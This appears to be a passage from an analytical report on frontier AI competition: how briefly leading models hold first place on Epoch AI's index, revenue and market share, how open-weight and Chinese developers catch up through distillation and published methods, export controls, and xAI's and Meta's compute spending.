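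Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 on 29 February 2024, after 352 days, but by only 0.3 points. Epoch's 90% confidence range for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the two models were practically level. The first leader whose whole range lies above GPT-4's is o1-mini, released in September 2024 by OpenAI, which also made GPT-4. By that strict test, no model was clearly ahead of GPT-4 for eighteen months. GPT-4's lead may, however, have ended three weeks before Claude 3 Opus overtook it. Google released Gemini Ultra in early February 2024 and reported that it beat GPT-4 on most tests, but Epoch's September scores do not include it.

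Rivals could not respond quickly because they had to gather staff and compute and then spend months training a model. OpenAI had also published almost nothing about how it built GPT-4. Korinek and Vipra (2024) write in *Concentrating Intelligence* that the rapid rise of language models surprised both of Google's AI laboratories, although Google researchers had invented the design these models use. Anthropic knew more about OpenAI's methods because former OpenAI employees had founded it. Departing employees had similarly spread pairs trading beyond Morgan Stanley.

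Korinek and Vipra counted 16 developers that, by November 2024, had models ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers to the same request. By then, however, the best models had also improved.

### Short stays at the top, long stays for OpenAI

In July 2026 Epoch AI compared how long each leading model had stayed in first place. GPT-4 led longest, at 352 days, followed by OpenAI's o1 at 98 days. Epoch counted 17 leading models since GPT-4, with a median stay of about seven weeks. The median is still seven weeks when calculated from the September scores.

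*GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, in The Decoder, reported this as the lead changing hands 17 times, but OpenAI often replaced its own model. On the September scores, OpenAI made 12 of the 17 leading models, Anthropic three and Google two. First place passed from one firm to another only nine times.

| Firm in first place | From | Days | Leading models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14 March 2023 | 352 | GPT-4 |
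| Anthropic | 29 February 2024 | 40 | Claude 3 Opus |
| OpenAI | 9 April 2024 | 72 | GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o |
| Anthropic | 20 June 2024 | 84 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| OpenAI | 12 September 2024 | 194 | o1-mini, o1 |
| Google | 25 March 2025 | 22 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 216 | o3, o3-pro, GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro |
| Google | 18 November 2025 | 23 | Gemini 3 Pro |
| OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 180 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro |
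| Anthropic | 9 June 2026 | 84 by 1 September | Claude Fable 5 |

OpenAI was in first place for about 86% of the days between GPT-4's release and June 2026. Excluding GPT-4's long lead, OpenAI's share is about 80%. Three of its later periods in first place lasted around six or seven months each, but no single model since GPT-4 has led for 100 days. A company that releases a better model every two months will have short-lived leading models even if no rival catches it. Meta, xAI and Chinese developers have not held first place. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese developers have lagged by an average of seven months since 2023.

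A large lead could also disappear quickly. OpenAI's o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. When OpenAI released the full version in December 2024, it was 7.5 points ahead of the best model from any other firm, slightly more than GPT-4's lead over Claude 2. But Anthropic was less than a point behind by late February, and Google overtook o1 in March. One likely reason is that rivals could add reasoning to models they already had.

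The top models changed again in autumn 2026. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. In November, newer versions of the same two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, topped the index.

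### What the index leaves out

Some changes of leader may not be real. Epoch counts any increase in the top score as a new leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It also recalculates old scores whenever it adds models or benchmarks. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had taken first place from GPT-5.5 Pro, with 161 points to 160. In Epoch's July analysis, GPT-5.5 Pro led by 0.3 points. By September, Fable 5 was ahead again by 0.8 points, although neither firm had released anything new under those names. If Epoch counted only clear differences, several of the leads would be moderately longer.

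A single average also hides what each model is good at, so a programmer and a mathematician could reasonably disagree about which firm was ahead. GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics with 170 points but scored 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167.

Other rankings have different leaders. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra second. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, placed the same model first on 206 tasks from fields including chip design, law and finance, though they found it poor at software engineering. A model that ranks first may still not be good enough for a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

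Developers can also train their models to do well on popular benchmarks, which raises their scores without improving their other work as much. Safety measures can lower scores. Fable 5, for example, passes some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's tests. Depending on how a tester handles those tasks, the result may measure two models instead of one.

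The index's largest omission is probably unreleased models, so it cannot rule out a large private lead. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, seven months before the public could use it. If every developer waited equally long, release dates would still show the correct gaps between them, but a developer that waits longer than its rivals is further ahead than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that selected partners of Anthropic were using Claude Mythos Preview to find software flaws before the company released the model more widely. Anthropic did not release the later Claude Mythos 5 to the public either, so outsiders could not test it independently.

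### Users, revenue and profit

OpenAI's early lead in capability came with a large lead in sales. At the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI. Microsoft, which sold products built on OpenAI's models, received another 30%, and Google received 7%.

ChatGPT kept its lead in users much longer than any OpenAI model kept first place on the index. In 2026, its share of assistant use fell below 50% for the first time, according to *The end of the AI honeymoon?* (Hale, 2026). It still had more than a billion monthly users, but Google's Gemini was gaining on it. Most people keep using the assistant they know, or try one that is already on their phone, without checking a leaderboard. Google can offer Gemini through its search engine and phone software.

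Anthropic now leads in revenue. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI. Part of the difference comes from accounting, because Anthropic counts sales through partners in full. In October 2026, Axios reported that counting OpenAI's sales the same way raised an estimate of its yearly revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion. A similar adjustment would bring OpenAI's third-quarter revenue to about $14 billion, still less than Anthropic's.

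Anthropic earned more than OpenAI even though it had led the index for only about a tenth of the time up to June 2026. Pejic thinks OpenAI made a mistake by putting individual users ahead of businesses. Businesses often use language models through an API, which connects the model to their own software. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm that owns part of Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of this business spending, nearly twice OpenAI's share. Menlo's earlier estimates for 2023 gave OpenAI 50% and Anthropic 12%. Programming is one of the main things businesses pay for, so Anthropic's strength in software engineering may have been worth more than first place overall.

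Neither firm has yet turned its lead into a steady profit. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter, more than its revenue. Pejic puts OpenAI's operating loss at 24 times Anthropic's. If both figures use the same measure, Anthropic lost about $450 million.

### How readily customers switch

A program that uses a model through an API sends text and receives text back, so switching suppliers can be as simple as changing a setting. The company also has to check that its instructions still work with the new model, and software tuned carefully to one model may do worse with another.

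Andrey Fradkin studied how customers choose among models in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach many firms' models through one connection. Customers took up new models quickly, and usage settled within weeks. Some new models mainly took usage from existing ones, while others mainly added usage. Many applications used several models at once, which economists call multihoming.

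Multihoming, or using several models at once, weakens the winner-take-all effect. Suppose model A is better for 60% of a company's tasks and model B is better for the other 40%. If the company has to choose one model, it chooses A, and B earns nothing. If it can use both, B gets 40% of the work despite being worse overall. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (2025), by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, found a similar pattern in data from OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service. The leading models changed frequently, and no single model dominated every kind of use.

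OpenRouter's customers probably switch more than most, since the service exists to make switching easy. Menlo's *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* found much less movement among businesses. Over the previous year, 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier, 23% had changed nothing, and 11% had switched suppliers. A developer that falls behind for a few weeks will therefore still have most of its business customers when its next model comes out. Individual subscribers have a further reason to stay with one supplier, because they already pay a flat monthly fee and would have to pay a second one to use a rival regularly.

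### Why the market might concentrate

In their first draft, from September 2023, Korinek and Vipra described OpenAI as the single dominant firm in the language model market, with a large technical lead. By November 2024 they were describing fierce competition, but they still thought the economics of language models could eventually leave the market with one firm or a few.

They argue first that training a model is expensive and serving each extra customer is cheap, a combination that favours the firm with the most customers in any industry. They cite estimates that the compute to train Google's Gemini Ultra cost $130 million in 2023 and that such spending had been growing about threefold a year. At that rate, the equivalent model in 2026 would cost nearly $4 billion.

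The inputs are also scarce. Korinek and Vipra expected the shortage of compute to continue. Few people know how to build a frontier model (one of the most capable at the time), and learning takes years. Many of them already work for the leading firms, so a newcomer has to pay a premium to hire them away. Data have become harder to collect. By 2024, 79% of American news sites were blocking OpenAI's data-gathering software, so a newcomer may have less text than earlier developers could gather freely.

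Korinek and Vipra compare this with the early years of online platforms, when many firms accepted heavy losses in the hope of being among the few survivors. Some AI developers have already given up competing. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own models, and paid $650 million for a licence. Amazon and Google made similar deals with two other start-ups, Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of competing played an important part in all three deals.

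They also give reasons why the market might not concentrate as much as social networks did. A person gains little when somebody else joins ChatGPT, whereas a social network is useless without other users. A firm with more users collects more data for improving its models, but Korinek and Vipra do not consider this the main source of quality. The value of extra data may also shrink fast enough for a smaller rival to catch up. Finally, the market is growing along with the cost of training, and they could not tell which would grow faster.

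### Whether models have become interchangeable

A more sceptical view is that no developer will keep a profitable lead, because models are becoming interchangeable goods like wheat or electricity. In a memo leaked in May 2023, when GPT-4 was still far ahead, a Google engineer argued that neither Google nor OpenAI had any lasting protection against free models that anyone could modify.

The LMSYS leaderboard gave this view some support in 2024. It uses the rating system from chess, in which the chance that people prefer model A's answer to model B's is

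*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*Δ*/400)),

where *Δ* is A's rating minus B's. In November 2024, the top model from OpenAI was 37 points ahead of Google's, which gave it a 55.3% chance of winning a comparison. Against Anthropic's model, in fourth place, its chance was 57.7%. For identical models it would be 50%. The improvement over time was larger, as the same OpenAI model had about a 71% chance of beating the original GPT-4.

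If two firms sell the same product, each can win all the customers by charging slightly less than the other, so the price falls until it only just covers the cost of serving one more customer. Economists call this Bertrand competition. Korinek and Vipra thought the market for language models was close to it in 2024, because many observers believed that prices barely covered the cost of running the models. OpenAI had cut its price for a given amount of text by 92% in less than 20 months, though part of that cut must have come from cheaper ways of running models.

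Developers can't earn back the cost of training if competition pushes prices down to the cost of running their models. Suppose two developers each spend $1 billion to train a model, and running it costs $2 per million tokens, the short pieces of text in which developers measure use. If the models are identical, the price falls to $2 and each developer loses its $1 billion. If customers consider one model worth 50 cents more, its developer can charge $2.50, but must sell 2,000 trillion tokens to recover its training costs. That is about 5.5 trillion tokens a day if its lead lasts a year, or about 41 trillion if it lasts seven weeks. A developer with such a short lead needs a huge number of customers or some other reason for them to stay.

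However, customers treat models as different products. Demirer and colleagues found that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, were about 90% cheaper than comparable closed ones. Buyers would not pay ten times as much for one version of an interchangeable good. Demirer and colleagues also estimated that a 10% price cut increases use by only slightly more than 10% in the short run. If models were interchangeable, a small price cut would attract most of a rival's customers.

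Small differences in quality also matter more as customers give models longer tasks. Suppose a task has 100 steps and fails if any step goes wrong. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 37% of such tasks, while one that is right 99.5% of the time finishes 61%. Hardly anyone would notice the difference on a single step. Models that seem interchangeable on short questions, which made up much of the LMSYS comparison, may perform very differently on a programming task that takes a day.

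Three firms with similar models can therefore earn very different amounts. Pejic expects the three to become two, Anthropic and Google, because Anthropic's stock market listing gave it access to money that OpenAI will struggle to match. That forecast may become outdated as quickly as Korinek and Vipra's description of 2023. OpenAI had one of the two top models on Epoch's index in November 2026, and firms that were briefly behind have regained first place many times. But if the cost of staying near the front keeps rising, OpenAI will have to keep finding investors willing to cover losses larger than its revenue.

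## DeepSeek and the open-weight developers: how followers catch up

The Chinese developer DeepSeek came close to the leaders in January 2025 without any outside investors. Its money came from High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng, an engineer from Zhejiang University, had founded with friends in the mid-2010s. High-Flyer traded Chinese shares by computer, using methods related to statistical arbitrage, and increasingly relied on machine learning. At its peak in 2021 it managed more than 100 billion yuan, or about $15 billion.

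Machine learning uses the same chips whether it predicts share prices or words. High-Flyer spent about 200 million yuan on its first AI computer and about 1 billion yuan on its second, and by 2022 it had roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. That October, the United States banned sales of the A100 to China. So when Liang set up DeepSeek as a separate company in July 2023, it started with chips that a new Chinese competitor could no longer legally buy, and with engineers who knew how to make thousands of them work together.

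### V3, R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and published the weights. In October 2025, Epoch AI gave V3 a score of 132.3, between OpenAI's GPT-4o (129.1) and the best version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet (133.6). OpenAI's reasoning model o1 was well ahead, at 140.6.

DeepSeek's own reasoning model, R1, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek trained it by giving V3 mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarding correct answers. The model learned to work through problems at greater length. An experimental version's success rate on a competition for American school students rose from about 16% to 71% during training. The finished R1 scored 79.8%, compared with 79.2% for o1. A week after the release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors worried that good models might need far fewer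 chips.

V3's training cost of $5.6 million alarmed them. According to DeepSeek's technical report, training took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, which DeepSeek priced at $2 an hour, roughly the cost of renting. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000.

DeepSeek said the $5.6 million excluded earlier research and experiments. It also excluded salaries and the price of the chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would cost about $61 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

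V3 was cheap to train, but less unusual than the headlines suggested. It used about an eighth as much compute as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Epoch AI's estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that a saving of that size fit the existing trend, because costs fall about fourfold a year and V3 was somewhat weaker than the best American models. Amodei runs a competitor and was making a case for tighter chip controls, but the compute estimates support his argument.

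DeepSeek's published figure of $5.6 million is closer to what a follower would pay to copy its model than to what DeepSeek spent. Suppose a developer tries eight designs at $2 million each, then trains the best one for $5.6 million, spending $21.6 million in total. A follower that reads which design worked can skip the trials and pay only the $5.6 million.

### Two ways to measure a gap

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure how far behind a follower is. The backward-looking gap is the time since the leader reached the follower's present level, which can be calculated from past scores. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, so estimating it requires a forecast.

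Suppose a leader had 140 points six months ago. It gained one point a month for three months, then found a better method and gained four a month for the next three, so it now has 155. The follower now has 140, the score the leader had six months ago, so it is six months behind. If it repeats the leader's path, it will also need six months to reach 155. If it misses the better method and gains only one point a month, it will need 15 months. If the leader's example helps it gain five points a month, it will need three months.

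The two measures differed for Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced in July 2026. scaling01 estimated that the best American models had reached its level 4.4 to 5.3 months earlier. But Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, available only to selected partners since April, was further ahead. The trend for the best Chinese models suggested that one would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release. Moonshot's own trend suggested a match in December 2026, about 8.6 months after the release.

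Moonshot may have been faster than that. In October it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Franzen (2026) describes in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* as a further-trained version of K3. K3.1 Pro scores higher on an Artificial Analysis index than Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considered about as capable as Mythos Preview. By that measure, Moonshot needed about six and a half months to catch up. This comparison is loose because scaling01's forecast used Epoch's index.

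### Estimates from two months to eight

From January 2023 to October 2025, the best open-weight models were an average of 3.5 months behind the best models of any kind on Epoch AI's index, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.3 months. For a while in 2024 there was no gap, because Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet until OpenAI released o1-mini.

Epoch AI found an average lag of four months, or eight points, for the period from January to late May 2026. The lag may not have grown, since four months is well within the range of the earlier estimate and Epoch had changed its method between the two.

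*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched it on Artificial Analysis's index. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights were published on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. DeepSeek-R1 had been 130 days behind at its release.

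In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that leading open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months on hacking and other cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, did about as well on short tests of particular skills as closed models released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older.

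The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the best American models, the longest estimate of the gap.

### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as catching up. Epoch AI re-estimates its scores many times from random samples of the test results. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leader if the open-weight model scores higher in at least 5% of those samples. If the open-weight model instead needed a higher central estimate, the lag for 2026 would be six months rather than four. The eight-point gap suggests a similar lag, since gaining eight points takes about seven months at the recent pace of about 14 points a year.

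The date of measurement matters too. A follower's lag grows by a day every day until it releases something better. If each new model is *r* months behind when it comes out, and *d* months pass between releases, the average lag is

*r* + *d*/2.

A developer that releases a model every four months, each two months behind when released, is four months behind on average, because its lag grows from two months to six before the next release. So Raschka's 64 days and Epoch's four months are compatible, although they come from different indexes.

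The choice of tests can make an even larger difference. scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, compared with 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch's index. More than half of the Intelligence Index's weight goes to tasks for AI agents and short programming problems, where K3 is strong. K3.1 Pro did even better on that index, scoring 55 at launch, according to Willison (2026) in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. That put it ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Google (both 53) and behind only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (58).

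The estimates also cover different groups of developers. Epoch's average lag of seven months for Chinese developers since 2023 is longer than its estimates for open-weight models, partly because Meta made some of the best open-weight models in the early years. None of these estimates can fully account for unreleased models.

### How followers learn from leaders

Followers can learn much of what they need from published research. Google researchers published the basic design of modern language models in 2017. The leaders publish much less now, and OpenAI neither explained how it had trained o1 nor showed users the model's full reasoning. But rivals still learned from o1's release that training a model to reason at length was worth the expense. DeepSeek then published how it had trained R1, and other developers could copy the method.

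Open weights save followers more work, because a developer can download a model, study how it is built and continue training it. Moonshot closely based the design of its earlier model Kimi K2 on DeepSeek-V3.

People also carry knowledge between companies, as they did in statistical arbitrage. California makes most non-compete agreements unenforceable, so staff at AI developers there can move to a rival more easily than staff at many trading firms. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, studied for a doctorate in the United States and did research with Google scientists. DeepSeek relied less on people who had worked for the leading American developers. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution found in 2025 that more than half of its researchers had never left China to study or work.

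Training also gets cheaper while a follower waits. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, if a model costs $100 million to train today, an equally good one would cost about $71 million in four months and $35 million in a year, even if chip prices didn't fall.

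A good design can save much more. The compute for training is roughly

6 × (parameters used per token) × (training tokens),

where parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns. Llama 3.1 used all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V3 trained on 14.8 trillion but used only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each one. It therefore needed less than a tenth of the compute, and it scored about four points higher on Epoch's index when it came out five months later.

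### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek's researchers tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When they trained the model to reason by trial and error, as they had trained R1, it solved 47% of the problems in the school competition. The same model solved 72.6% when they trained it on solutions written by R1 instead. Copying R1's reasoning was much cheaper than developing it, and for a small model it worked better than trial and error.

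It is unclear how much distillation from closed models has helped followers. OpenAI said in early 2025 that it had signs that DeepSeek had distilled from closed models, and scaling01 notes that Anthropic has repeatedly traced such attempts to Chinese developers. Since about autumn 2025, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index, even though their developers have less compute. Distillation may be one reason, but scaling01 also points out that catching up is easier once the leaders have shown what works, and that developers can train specifically for well-known tests. It adds that picking out the two fastest-improving Chinese developers exaggerates the trend.

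The leading developers forbid rivals from training on their models' outputs. They also hide their models' full reasoning, look for suspicious patterns of use and restrict access from China. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that new American limits on compute and tighter blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic were delaying Chinese models such as Z.ai's GLM-5.5. A US House committee concluded in April 2025 that DeepSeek had very probably used distillation unlawfully.

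Such measures can make distillation slower and more expensive but are unlikely to end it, because a developer that sells answers to millions of customers cannot keep those answers secret.

### Chip controls and scarce compute

The US government has more direct control over chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules by slowing the links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that reduced the delays this caused. The United States banned sales of the H800 to China in 2023. Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been DeepSeek's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was.

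Chinese developers have also rented chips in data centres abroad, and in November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to restrict the practice. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* describes the government and American AI companies as shutting off methods Chinese developers had long relied on.

Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects this interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). By the formula above, if each release were still two months behind, the average lag would rise from five months to eight. The real effect could be larger if having less compute also made Moonshot's models weaker, or smaller if another open-weight developer released models in the meantime.

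Compute is getting scarcer for everyone. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in mid-2026 that the world's capacity to run models was growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand was growing about tenfold. A follower with few chips has to divide them among serving customers, running experiments and training its next model.

Four years of export controls have not clearly lengthened the lag, but followers might have caught up sooner without them. Developers such as DeepSeek could also still use chips bought earlier or designed to comply with the rules. If the new restrictions close off the alternatives, they will be a better test of how much compute matters.

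### Whether followers are as useful as their scores suggest

One objection is that followers match the leaders on well-known tests but not at real work. CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro support this. V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, but CAISI chose its own tests in advance, and two of them were not public.

| Test | Public? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
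|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Yes | 96% | 94% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| PortBench (programming) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (reasoning) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |

The public tests in this table are also easier for the best models, so a gap between them is harder to see. CAISI therefore combined all its results into one scale that accounts for difficulty. On that scale, GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of V4 Pro, so on a task that V4 Pro had an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

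Kimi K3 had a similar weakness. On Moonshot's own list of 35 tests, which included no cyber tests, it beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 never gained full control of the target software in 41 attempts to exploit flaws, while the best models did so in 20 on average. It completed 17 of the 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the shortfall.

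Followers' models have become more useful. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, but that Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. It reports that Fireworks, a company that runs open-weight models for customers, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day, about twice what OpenAI's API had handled in late March.

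Followers' models are also often much cheaper. AISI calculated that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cyber tasks that both models always solved. Customers have little reason to pay for the stronger model when both can do their work reliably.

The objection is therefore partly right, because followers are further behind on unfamiliar and long tasks than on popular tests. But the lag is still less than a year by the independent estimates.

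### Close to the front, but not past it

Many firms can now get within several months of the leaders. In November 2025 CAISI noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were building models as good as the best open-weight ones. By October 2026 these companies included Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars. None of them has led Epoch's index, however.

A follower can catch up by reading about a method, hiring someone who has used it or training on its results, but only after somebody else has made the method work. As the follower gets closer to the leaders, it has less left to copy and has to make its own discoveries with less compute than they have.

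Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which a leading developer makes an advance, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance. They find that the time open-weight developers take to catch up has halved with each new period, from early scaling to reasoning models to agents. This is weak evidence of a lasting trend, because there are only three periods and the tests were chosen separately for each. Even if followers are catching up faster, their average lag could stay fairly stable if the leaders' advances come more often.

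The same lag now means a larger difference in ability, because progress is faster. According to scaling01, the length of programming task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every four months, so a follower four months behind can handle tasks about half as long as the leader's. In the years up to early 2025, when the doubling time was about seven months, a follower with the same lag could handle tasks about two-thirds as long.

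The lag limits how long the leaders can charge a high price for any one ability before a much cheaper open-weight model offers something close to it.

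## xAI and Meta: whether money can buy a place at the front

DeepSeek and Moonshot had skilled engineers but could not legally buy the best chips. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, and Elon Musk's xAI faced no such ban and had tens of billions of dollars to spend, but neither has held first place on Epoch AI's capabilities index. If compute is the main barrier to entry, both should have been able to buy their way past it.

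### What it costs to compete

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, which came out in July 2025, cost $490 million to train and took 246 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100. A cluster of 200,000 H100s would take about 51 days to supply that much chip time. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* reports that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's did in 2023. In 2024 Epoch AI found that such costs had been growing 2.4-fold a year, a rate that would have raised them 18-fold by July 2026. The true rise could be larger than tenfold, because developers reveal so little about their newest models that the estimates may miss some expensive runs.

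Before training the finished model, developers pay for experiments, artificial training data and models they never release, according to Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute for research and training at $4.1 billion. A run as expensive as Grok 4's would be about 12% of that. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai spent $140 million and $180 million, less than it cost to train Grok 4 once. They could skip much of the exploration because they were following other developers.

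Developers also need compute to serve their customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*.

The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of the compute five American developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents. The last column shows how many days each developer spent in first place on the capabilities index between GPT-4's release and 1 September 2026.

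| Developer | Compute in use (millions of H100s) | 90% range | Days in first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 1,014 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 45 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 208 |
| Meta | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 0 |
| xAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 0 |

The two developers with the least compute are also the two that have never led. But Meta probably didn't have much less compute than Anthropic, and may have had more.

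A one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion up front, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. OpenAI was using about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, so a newcomer that wanted to own as much would need about $72 billion. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute instead. Renting spreads the cost over several years, but they have to convince data centre owners that they will be able to pay.

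By mid-2025, about a dozen organisations had trained a model with at least half as much compute as GPT-4. When a developer keeps its compute figures secret, Epoch AI looks for models that score as well as others known to have used that much. Grok 4 took more than ten times as much compute as GPT-4, and probably only a handful of organisations have trained anything on that scale.

### xAI's fast start

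Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. The team included researchers from Google and OpenAI. xAI's first model, Grok-1, came out that November and was closer to OpenAI's older GPT-3.5 than to GPT-4.

In 2024 xAI raised $12 billion and built a data centre called Colossus in a disused factory in Memphis. It installed 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days, then doubled the number in another 92. Grok 3, which xAI trained there, reached the top of the LMSYS leaderboard in February 2025. Grok 4, released in July, was about a month behind the trend of the best models on Epoch's index.

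xAI took a little under two years to get from nothing to a model near the front, compared with about thirty years for TSMC in chips.

xAI has since fallen back. It became part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 and now trades as SpaceXAI. Its next large model, Grok 5, was due in the first quarter of 2026 but had still not appeared in early December, according to the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026). SpaceXAI has released a series of updates in the meantime. As Moon (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*, it trained the July update with Cursor, a company that makes programming tools.

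In November, Musk conceded that the forthcoming Grok 4.8 was not as good as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. He thought Grok 5 should be able to beat it, perhaps in two or three months. By then Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Fable 5.2.

Part of the delay seems to come from engineering. 新智元 reports that the company spent six to eight months rewriting the software it uses to train and run models. Grok 5 is also very large. Musk first said it would have 6 trillion parameters, twice as many as Grok 4, and later mentioned a 10-trillion version without saying which would become Grok 5.

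### Renting chips to a rival

In May 2026, while Grok 5 was in training, SpaceX agreed to rent Colossus and part of a newer site, Colossus II, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. The companies later enlarged the deal. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, according to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). 新智元 puts the number of chips at about 325,000.

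SpaceX had struggled to use the first site for Grok. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the site had an ageing network and a mix of Nvidia chip generations. SpaceX had also faced delays when it tried to connect the site to two others more than ten miles away.

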